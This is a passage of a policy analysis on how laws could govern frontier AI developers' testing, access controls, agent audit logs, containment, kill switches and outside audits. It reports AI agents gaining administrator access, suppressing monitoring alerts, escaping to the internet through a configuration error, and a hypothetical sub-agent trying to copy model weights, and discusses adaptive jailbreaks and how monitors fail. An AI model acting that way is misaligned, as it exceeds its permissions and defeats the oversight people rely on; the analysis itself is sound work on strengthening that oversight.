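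Those numbers suggest that the model adds a great deal. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new an idea was. Anthropic decided that the weaknesses mattered more. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. An inspector could confirm that the exercise took place and that the graders gave these scores, but would have no standard to consult on whether a 3 for feasibility outweighs 15 days of saved work.

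The decisions on earlier models depended on judgement in the same way. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic called its conclusion on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for any previous model. Mythos 5.1 then matched the best human performers on the RNA design task, but Anthropic still placed it below CB-2 because it regards its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 places that model below CB-2 too, partly because it did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Comparing each model with the previous one is reasonable for a single release, but many modest improvements could add up to a dangerous model without any one of them looking decisive.

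A numerical threshold would not necessarily have settled the question. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that speeds up its own research, defined partly as doubling the pace of progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimated speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that Anthropic could not rule out having reached 2. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold, but a day after the release it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

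Anthropic had also tightened its biological safeguards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it judged that neither model reached CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making such steps systematic by setting warning levels based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. Each level would cover a narrower question than CB-2 does, which would help an inspector, but somebody would still have to choose the levels.

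### What 300 clean trials prove

A rule could easily require a minimum number of trials, so it is worth working out what a clean record proves. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with probability *p* each time someone asks for it, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

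(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A developer with that record can't rule out that one request in a hundred succeeds, which would mean 10,000 dangerous answers to a million such requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

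The trials must also be independent. If testers reword ten questions 30 times each, they may learn little more than they would from ten trials, for which the exact bound is about 26%.

Even 1% is optimistic when the attacker adapts. The formula treats requests as random draws from a fixed pool, but a real attacker studies each refusal and changes the next attempt. A wording that almost nobody would find by chance may work nearly every time, and whoever finds it can share it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. An attacker who doesn't adapt but makes 300 independent attempts against a 1% failure rate still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

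Testers should search for weaknesses as an attacker would, which is called red-teaming. Red-teaming a model's safeguards is much closer to penetration testing than measuring the model's abilities is. Testers can write down a jailbreak that works, colleagues can repeat it, and the developer can block it and invite them to try again. A legislature could prescribe this part of safety testing almost as section 500.5 prescribes penetration testing.

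### What a rule can fix now

For capability evaluations, a rule can already fix much of how developers test. The requirements below are illustrative.

| Subject | Possible requirement | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Evaluate before extensive internal use and again before release | Dates of the tests, first internal use and release |
| Tester access | Give testers a version without refusal training, and the model's written reasoning | Access logs and a statement from the testers |
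| Minimum effort | Allow at least the computing and tools that any customer can buy | Budget and settings for each run |
| Records | Keep every prompt, setting, output and score, including abandoned runs | Whether repeating a sample of runs gives similar results |
| Retesting | Test again after further training, new tools or weaker safeguards | The log of changes against the test dates |
| Acting on findings | Decide in writing on each serious finding before going ahead | Signed decisions and their dates |

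Some of this is close to existing law or practice. California's transparency reports, which include risk assessment results, are due before a developer releases or modifies a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment, so a rule on internal use would have some precedent. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluations as integral "along the entire model lifecycle".

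The Code also requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what likely misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Elicitation might involve giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. "State of the art" is open to argument, so the table ties the minimum to what customers can buy. That minimum may be too low for a model that a hostile government steals, but an inspector can check it against a price list.

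The test set and the pass mark are harder to prescribe. A public list of tests would tempt developers to train their models on it, and questions could leak into training data by accident. Anthropic trusts its RNA test partly because the sequences are unpublished. A supervisor could keep its own secret tests, but it would need specialists to write them and replace them as models improved.

Schuett and colleagues recommend broad principles at first, with close oversight and more specific rules over time. They assume regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. That seems right for the choice of tests. But they also assume regulators have limited expertise, and close oversight requires a lot of expertise. DIGIT hired its first full-time employee only in September, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need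 to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

### Section 500.5 rewritten for AI

The illustrative clause below follows the structure of section 500.5 of the *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* as closely as possible.

Each large frontier developer shall, in accordance with its frontier AI framework, write and follow procedures for finding and limiting dangerous capabilities in its frontier models. The developer shall:

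1. have a qualified internal or external party evaluate each frontier model, both with its safeguards and without them, before extensive internal use, before release and at least every six months afterwards;
2. run automated tests as often as its risk assessment indicates, and promptly after any material change to the model, its tools or its safeguards;
3. monitor for newly discovered ways to draw out dangerous abilities or defeat safeguards; and
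4. respond to what it finds in a timely way, starting with the greatest risks.

Some of the wording of penetration testing rules carries over well. A bank's testers must attack its systems from both outside and inside, and testing a model with and without safeguards is a fair equivalent, because a thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards. The word "qualified" carries over less well, because a good evaluation of biological risk needs people who understand viruses and people who know how to get the most out of a model, and no accepted credential covers both.

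Fixed intervals also matter less than they do in penetration testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about six months, so most of the useful testing would happen before internal use and release. The six-monthly test would mainly catch older models that had become more capable because people had built better tools for them.

The fourth duty fits AI models worst. A bank loses nothing by patching a login flaw, but removing a model's knowledge of virology would also make it less useful to doctors. Developers usually leave the knowledge in place and restrict access to it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards that block most biology research tasks and hand them to an older model. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, although Anthropic considers the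 safeguards equally robust. Both the old and new safeguards would satisfy the clause, so an inspector could not use it to decide whether the new ones are too loose.

A developer could also comply by running easy tests. Section 500.5 has the same loophole, but a bank has a reason to test well because poor testing leaves its own money and customers exposed. An AI developer has less reason, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers and a bad test result could prevent a launch.

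The requirements in the table would close part of this loophole. It would help more if the developer also had to tell the supervisor, before testing starts, which results would make it delay or restrict the model. If it then went ahead despite such a result, it would have to explain why. The supervisor wouldn't need to know the right pass mark, and the developer's answer to Mowshowitz's question about what number would have triggered the threshold would be on record. A developer could still set the mark too high, or raise it as its models improved, but the supervisor would see it do so.

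### Safety cases

Another approach is to require an argument instead of a list of tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. To write one, a developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Aerospace, nuclear and car companies have long used safety cases.

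The section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, has this form. It makes eight numbered claims, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the one that fails. Two of the claims are that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

This suits a field where tests go out of date quickly. If a model becomes too capable for a test, the developer has to find other support for the claim or withdraw it. A legislature could prescribe the form of the argument and the deadline for filing it without choosing the tests.

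The main objection is that the value of a safety case depends on the competence of the person who judges it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models were not capable of scheming, which means secretly working towards goals of their own. The outside reviewers found important shortcomings, which they attributed more to the state of the field than to the company. An official without comparable expertise might have accepted the case. The reviewers also warned that developers who write their own cases face confirmation bias and conflicting incentives.

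Safety cases can also become less reliable as models change. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported only what had changed since its earlier argument. Better capabilities had weakened two of the main claims, but Anthropic considered its conclusions still sound. Mowshowitz broadly agreed but feared that a developer could keep dismissing small changes until the argument no longer held. A supervisor could guard against this by requiring a complete new case at fixed intervals and giving it to reviewers who had not approved the previous one.

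## What access controls and audit trails can a rule require?

A safety case for a restricted model is worth little if someone steals the weights. Part 500's rules on access, logins and records address a similar danger at banks. When the user is a person, most of these rules would work at a frontier developer with little change.

### Rules that banks already follow

"Least privilege" means giving each user only the access that their job requires. The table below applies this principle and four other controls from Part 500 to a frontier developer's most sensitive assets. The details are illustrative.

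| Control | Model weights | Training code | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A few named people may copy the files | Each team may change only its own code | Project teams may use the model; fewer people may use versions without safeguards |
| Access review | Every three months | Every year | With each new version |
| Multi-factor login | Physical token for anyone who can reach the storage | For every change | For every session |
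| Leavers | End access within the hour | End access the same day | The same, including for outside testers when a project ends |
| Logs | Every copy and transfer | Every change, with its author and approver | Every session, with the version and safeguards in use |

An inspector could check much of this without knowing anything about AI. The developer would hand over a list of every account that can copy the weights, and the inspector would compare it with the current staff list. This check suits weights because few people need a copy. Most researchers only need to run the model, which they can do without access to the files.

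Training code is harder to restrict because researchers constantly reuse one another's work. It still needs protection, because a rival could use it to reproduce a model and a saboteur could change it to alter what a model learns. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that five sources described worries about access to code, research documentation and internal tools. OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems. Access reviews would give an inspector better evidence than either side's claims, although deciding who needs a piece of code still takes judgement.

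Part 500's limits on privileged accounts, set out in New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Access privileges and management*, would also carry over. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it was reducing "standing privileges", meaning powerful access that stays on when nobody needs it. New York already requires insurance brokers to limit such access in much the same way.

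The DFS timetable would suit frontier developers less well. DFS gave firms 18 months, until 1 May 2025, to meet the amended access rules, and gave large firms the same time to centralise their logs, according to Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023). A frontier developer can release several models in that time. OpenAI began rebuilding its research environment within weeks of the July incident, so a shorter deadline seems feasible for companies with that much engineering talent.

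### When the insider is a model

An AI agent needs credentials, such as digital keys that let it read files, run code or send messages. Part 500's definition of a privileged account includes "service accounts", which software uses for tasks such as a bank's nightly backup. Unlike backup software, which does the same thing every night, an agent chooses its next step as it goes and can take one that nobody foresaw.

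OpenAI employees can use unreleased models that have access to the internet and company systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In November, California sued the company over its testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that swarms of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

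If the allegation is right, the most dangerous insider at a developer may be one of its own models. The controls in the table then need different wording:

- **Least privilege** should follow the task instead of the job. An agent that summarises test results needs to read those results for an hour, even if the engineer who started it can open much more. An agent that starts other agents should not be able to give them more access than it has.
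- **Yearly access reviews** do little for an agent that exists for an afternoon. Reviewers should look at the standard sets of permissions that the company gives to each kind of agent.
- **Multi-factor login** assumes a person with a phone or a token. For agents, the nearest equivalent is a short-lived key that works only for one job, with a person's approval for sensitive steps such as moving weights.
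- **Removal of leavers** becomes automatic expiry. When the job ends, its keys should stop working without anyone having to remember to cancel them.

A rule could prescribe all four, and an inspector could test them on a sample of jobs. The developer would still be responsible for deciding how much access a task requires, as a bank is.

### What the log has to contain

Section 500.6 of Part 500 requires a bank to be able to reconstruct its material transactions. The equivalent for AI agents is being able to reconstruct who or what took an action, on whose instructions and with what permission.

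An audit trail needs to show how an agent's actions fit together, because a list of separate actions isn't enough. OpenAI found that checking one action at a time, as many safety controls do, no longer works well for models that run for hours, days or weeks, because the intent may show only in the whole sequence. For example, an agent may have permission to read a confidential document and to send a message, but whether the message is a leak depends on what the agent read earlier.

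In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an agent to compare two versions of an unreleased model on a set of chemistry questions. The agent starts a second agent to run half the test, and the second agent tries to copy the model's weights to a different group of computers.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 9 March, 14:02:17 |
| Identity | Agent 7-B, running model M4; agent 7-A started it |
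| Human owner | Engineer 3051, evaluation team |
| Instruction | "Run the chemistry set on version 40. Finish by 15:00." (from agent 7-A, with the engineer's original request attached) |
| Permissions at the time | May send questions to version 40 and save the answers; no access to weights; expires at 18:00 |
| Tool call | Copy the weights of version 40 to cluster C |
| Approval | None; copying weights needs two named people |
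| Result | The access system refused and alerted the security team |
| Full text | Location of the agent's written reasoning and output |

An investigator can see from this record that neither the engineer nor agent 7-A asked for a copy, and that the access system worked. The agent may have wanted faster computers to meet the deadline, which would be an innocent explanation. The investigator can check that against the agent's written reasoning, though such reasoning may leave out what influenced the model.

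If the log did not record that agent 7-A started agent 7-B, the investigator might never look at the instruction that set the deadline. If it recorded only current permissions, a later change to them could make a correct refusal look like a fault. Without a named human owner, nobody at the company would have to explain what the agents were doing.

The access system has to write the log, and agents must not be able to change it or turn it off, because an investigator can't rely on a log that the agents it covers could edit. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

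### Storing and reading the logs

If a developer runs 10,000 agents at once and each uses a tool every ten seconds, the agents would produce 1,000 records a second, or 86.4 million a day. At two kilobytes each, five years of records would fill about 315 terabytes, which is little for a company that rents or owns whole data centres. The complete prompts, outputs and reasoning might take up 100 times as much.

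A rule could therefore set two retention periods. The developer might keep the short records for five years, as banks keep theirs, and the full text for one year, or longer if it relates to an alert or an incident. Someone who discovered a theft of weights two years later could still find out which account copied them, but might not learn why an agent did so.

Keeping everything for as long as possible would also create risks. DFS penalised Healthplex partly for having no policy on deleting old emails, and a developer's logs could hold far more sensitive material. If agents work for customers, the logs contain customers' documents. They also contain employees' instructions, so a manager who searched them might learn that an employee had used an agent to draft a complaint to a regulator. The developer should also record every search of the logs and keep customers' text out of the short records.

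Trade secrets are a reason to leave the logs with the developer. Records of a training run reveal a lot about how the company builds its models, so a supervisor that collected them from every developer would be an attractive target for thieves. The supervisor could instead ask for particular extracts or read the logs on the developer's premises.

Most of the reading has to be automated. A person who read one record a second for eight hours a day would need 3,000 days to read one day's records in the example above. OpenAI monitors activity in several stages. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the tools the model used, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

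OpenAI estimates that monitoring an output takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to generate it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. Whatever that share is, a duty to read agents' logs would require far more computing power than a duty to keep them.

Automated monitors can also miss things, particularly if they share weaknesses with the models they watch. A rule could require the developer to plant harmless test events in its agents' activity and record how many its monitors catch. Outsiders can also check some of the results. Under an agreement announced in November, Apollo Research will see behaviour that OpenAI's systems flagged and records of how OpenAI intervened, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

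### How secure should the weights be?

The best-known security scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop at each.

| RAND level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders |
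| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND concluded that developers would need years of work and help from national security agencies to reach level 5. A law that required level 4 would be outcome-based and hard to enforce before a theft, because an inspector can't test a developer's defences against a real attack by a foreign intelligence service. A legislature could instead prescribe the measures RAND lists for each level, such as keeping the weights on a small number of closely guarded systems and reducing the number of people with access. It would have to revise those measures regularly, because frontier models now give ordinary criminals some of the skills that only the best-funded attackers had in 2024.

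The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to set a security goal that states which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. It also lists measures to protect unreleased weights, such as encryption, a register of every device that stores them, and multi-factor login for those with access. Signatories should audit that access at least every six months and run background checks on the staff concerned. The section on insider threats expressly covers models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage the company's work. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code is voluntary, but it comes closer to section 500.7 than any other frontier AI regime.

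The American state laws require much less. According to Fortune (2026), SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they protect their models from theft or tampering. A company with weak security could therefore comply by describing it accurately. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Stealing a model might therefore not count if nobody is hurt at the time.

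Developers' security claims are hard to compare. Google DeepMind tied its safety thresholds to RAND's scale in 2025, recommending level 2 for a model that gives low-skilled attackers serious help with weapons of mass destruction and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's security standard that year was meant to stop most criminal groups, but not states that specifically target the company. OpenAI said in an August 2026 post that it requires its "strictest level" of safeguards for its most advanced models, Astra, and for models specialised in cybersecurity. The post does not use RAND's scale, so an outsider cannot tell which RAND level those safeguards correspond to.

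According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also commits the company to halting development of any model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities until it has "specified" suitable safeguards and security standards. These abilities include planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human guidance. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached this level. It kept a significant number of Astra jobs paused until it could move them to a more secure environment, while others that met its new requirements went ahead. The commitment is voluntary, and OpenAI decides for itself when it has specified enough.

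### What OpenAI changed in 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from generating output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored these jobs one by one under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success on practice tasks) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced these steps on 18 August.

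Those controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

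OpenAI now trains frontier models with no live internet access. Models that need to practise browsing use an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should have no contact with. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had kept a few outside connections after July for measurement, logging and login services, and that the testing agents found weaknesses in almost every one of those services. OpenAI has since issued patches and tightened its network restrictions. This matters for rule-making because the systems that record what a model does can also give it a way out of the restricted network.

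OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name for stopping research jobs, which the company announced in November. Control Room gives each job an identification number when a researcher starts it. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. If someone orders a stop, Control Room withdraws the authorisation, and within 35 seconds the model stops producing output for that job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the delay comes from temporarily stored authorisations, which the company needs to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, all requests fail too.

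Researchers write and change their own code for each job, so a stop command inside that code might not work. Control Room avoids this problem because it cuts off the model's output regardless of what the job's code does.

### Which of these could a law require?

OpenAI adopted all of these measures voluntarily and could drop them. Engadget notes that OpenAI will restore internet access when better safeguards "justify" it, but that the company has not explained what those safeguards would have to achieve. The table below shows how the main measures could be written as rules.

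| Measure | Possible rule | How an inspector could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No live internet | Block all internet access during frontier training | Inspect the network settings and try to connect from inside | Logging and login services may need exceptions |
| Containment tests | Test the barriers every week with the strongest available model | Read the dates, findings and repairs | A half-hearted test also finds nothing |
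| Fast halt | Stop a model's output within one minute of an order | Pick a running job, order a stop and time it | The minute starts only when someone decides to act |
| Response to alerts | Pause within 30 minutes unless a named person records why the alert is false | Compare the times of alerts and pauses | It depends on the monitors noticing |
| Safety case for each job | Start no agent job without an approved case | Compare the list of jobs with the approvals | An approved case can still be a poor one |

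The fast halt is the easiest requirement to check, because an inspector could run the drill in an afternoon without understanding the model. The limit shouldn't be 35 seconds, though, since that number reflects how one company built its system and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. A limit of one minute would leave room for other designs.

A 35-second halt alone would have made little difference in September, because the delay of two and a half hours came mostly from people and procedures. The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* stresses. The rule on alerts is therefore more important. OpenAI already had such a rule in August. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, its system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they can't conclusively show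 within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert belonged in that category, the teams missed their own deadline by about two hours, which would have been a clear violation if the rule had been a legal duty with recorded times.

Strict deadlines could give developers a reason to make their monitors less sensitive, because every false alarm would interrupt expensive work. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a stop. A rule should require developers to give the supervisor both numbers, along with the results of planted tests, so that the supervisor can question a sudden fall in alerts.

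A law imposing the internet ban could either require developers to block access or prohibit any successful connection. Under the first rule, OpenAI could have argued in September that it had blocked access and made an honest mistake in the settings. Under the second, the same event would have been a violation however careful the company had been. The second rule would give developers more reason to test their barriers, but also more reason to keep quiet about what the tests found. A sensible compromise would require developers to block access and test their barriers, and penalise those that leave a known gap open.

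In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that safety cases, a form of structured safety documentation, "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This is close to asking for a legal duty. The company admits that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### OpenAI's proposal for SB 53

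In August OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported doubts that the changes could pass in the last days of the legislative session. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

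OpenAI stood to benefit from the proposed amendment because it had already built the monitoring, so most of the new costs would have fallen on its competitors. But a duty to monitor would also give SB 53 a minimum requirement that applies whatever a developer has written in its framework.

However, the proposed wording would leave two large gaps. It defines serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's systems. An agent that took over the developer's own servers, as California alleges happened at OpenAI, would not meet that definition, and neither would one that tampered with the developer's own weights. "Monitoring" is also vague enough that a company could watch a small sample of its training runs and claim to comply.

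A better amendment would cover every training or evaluation run in which a frontier model can use tools, and any attempt to get past security, whoever owns the system. It would also require a central register of jobs, like the one OpenAI now has. An inspector could then compare the register with the monitoring records, and any registered job without a monitoring record would be a violation.

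## Who should check a developer from outside?

An inspector can find out whether a developer kept to its own rules by comparing a register of jobs with the monitoring records. The comparison doesn't show whether those rules are strict enough, or whether a particular model is safe. People tend to call all three kinds of check an "audit", so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that two outside experts will spend a day trying to get past each new model's biological safeguards. An auditor can confirm from the contract and the experts' notes that this happened. A biosecurity specialist might object that one day is far too short, and a team that spent a month on the model might find a jailbreak that the two experts missed. In that case, the company would have followed its framework exactly and still released a dangerous model.

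The table shows who would answer each question from outside the company.

| Regime | Did the company follow its framework? | Is the framework adequate? | Is this model safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yearly auditor, from 2028 | The same auditor, but only for internal controls | Nobody |
| California | Nobody, unless the company hires an auditor | The same | The same |
| New York | Nobody | A state-backed research centre, with DIGIT | The centre, for released models only |
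| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed) | State-licensed examiners | Probably the same examiners | Unclear |
| EU Act and Code | The AI Office | The AI Office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission if it chooses |

### The Illinois audit

Cooley points out that neither California nor New York requires developers to undergo an independent audit. In Illinois, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

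*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. But under Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's text, the audit covers only "the requirements of this Section", which deals mainly with the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal-use risk and misleading statements. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. A developer that hid an incident could therefore get a clean audit, unless hiding it also broke the developer's own framework.

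The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor, and can choose a different one next year if it dislikes the report.

Auditors get access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read the documents on its premises. The Act doesn't mention access to the models or interviews with staff, so auditors might have to negotiate for either.

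The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how the developer designates and empowers the senior people responsible. No other provision in the state laws comes as close to examining a safety officer's real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing it.

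Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. Officials who ask to see the report itself also get access "with redactions", which the developer makes on the same grounds as in its other published documents. Another section exempts unredacted reports in officials' hands from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one occasionally, though they gave them no express right to demand it.

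Skipping the audit can cost a developer $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. An unfavourable audit carries no penalty of its own, but if it shows that the company broke its framework, the Attorney General can base a case on it. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in advance. A company that heeds this warning will prefer an auditor who writes cautiously.

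### California's optional audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors it recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. They may charge market rates but not fees that depend on the result, and their operations and management must be independent of the company they assess. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

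AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry, due by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. People can report misconduct by a registered auditor to the agency, which can investigate and remove the auditor. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. This would have mattered because the same few hundred specialists move between developers and the groups that test them.

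The two laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire them. SB 813 expressly does not require an audit, and a California Senate press release calls its framework voluntary. Earlier versions of the bill offered developers a reward. In one, a private body could certify a model, and if someone then sued over an injury, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law treats an audit only as relevant evidence.

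The legislature also removed a planned state commission that would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced standards for safety, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the removal and argued that impact assessments and risk management programmes could make companies accountable without the problems of third-party audits. But without an outside standard, an auditor can only check whether a developer has kept its own promises. The working groups that SB 813 sets up may eventually identify such a standard.

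### New York's centre and the EU's evaluators

An early draft of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly audit, which lawmakers gave up while negotiating the bill. The final rewrite was unlikely to restore it, because Governor Hochul modeled the rewrite on SB 53, which as signed does not require audits. It is less clear why lawmakers gave up the audit in the first place, but industry opposition and a shortage of firms able to do the work probably contributed.

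RAISE Act 2.0 would bring back outside checks in a stronger form, with examiners who need a state licence. Licensing allows the state to remove an incompetent or dishonest examiner, but it doesn't by itself stop a developer from looking for the most lenient licensed examiner.

New York has put money into a public alternative, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. The center has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. No developer can dismiss it for an unwelcome finding, but it has access only to what companies make public. Its independence will also depend on who the donors are.

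The EU's Code of Practice focuses on outside checks of the model. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked early enough and found nobody suitable. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 working days. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still go ahead, so the duty's effect depends on whether enough qualified evaluators are available.

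### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Illinois, California and the EU's Code all let developers choose their own auditors. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in western India.

The state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report a two-year trial they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system and kept the rest on the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second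 year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors knew what their clients needed. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

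The trial introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and the bonus together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. Other evidence suggests that payment matters. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and also when the same person had audited it before. The study was not an experiment, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways.

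Illinois and California's ban on fees that depend on an audit's findings still leaves auditors with a financial reason to avoid harsh reports. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year from a developer and can expect to keep the work for five years. If a harsh first report loses the client, the auditor loses $4 million in future fees, even though the fee for that report didn't depend on its findings.

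A state could copy the Gujarat system with few new mechanisms. New York and Illinois already charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering their laws, and could add the cost of audits to that bill. The supervisor would then assign the auditor, pay it a fixed fee and send a second team to repeat part of the work. If the first auditor confirmed that the developer had kept 60 promises in its framework, the second team might recheck ten of them.

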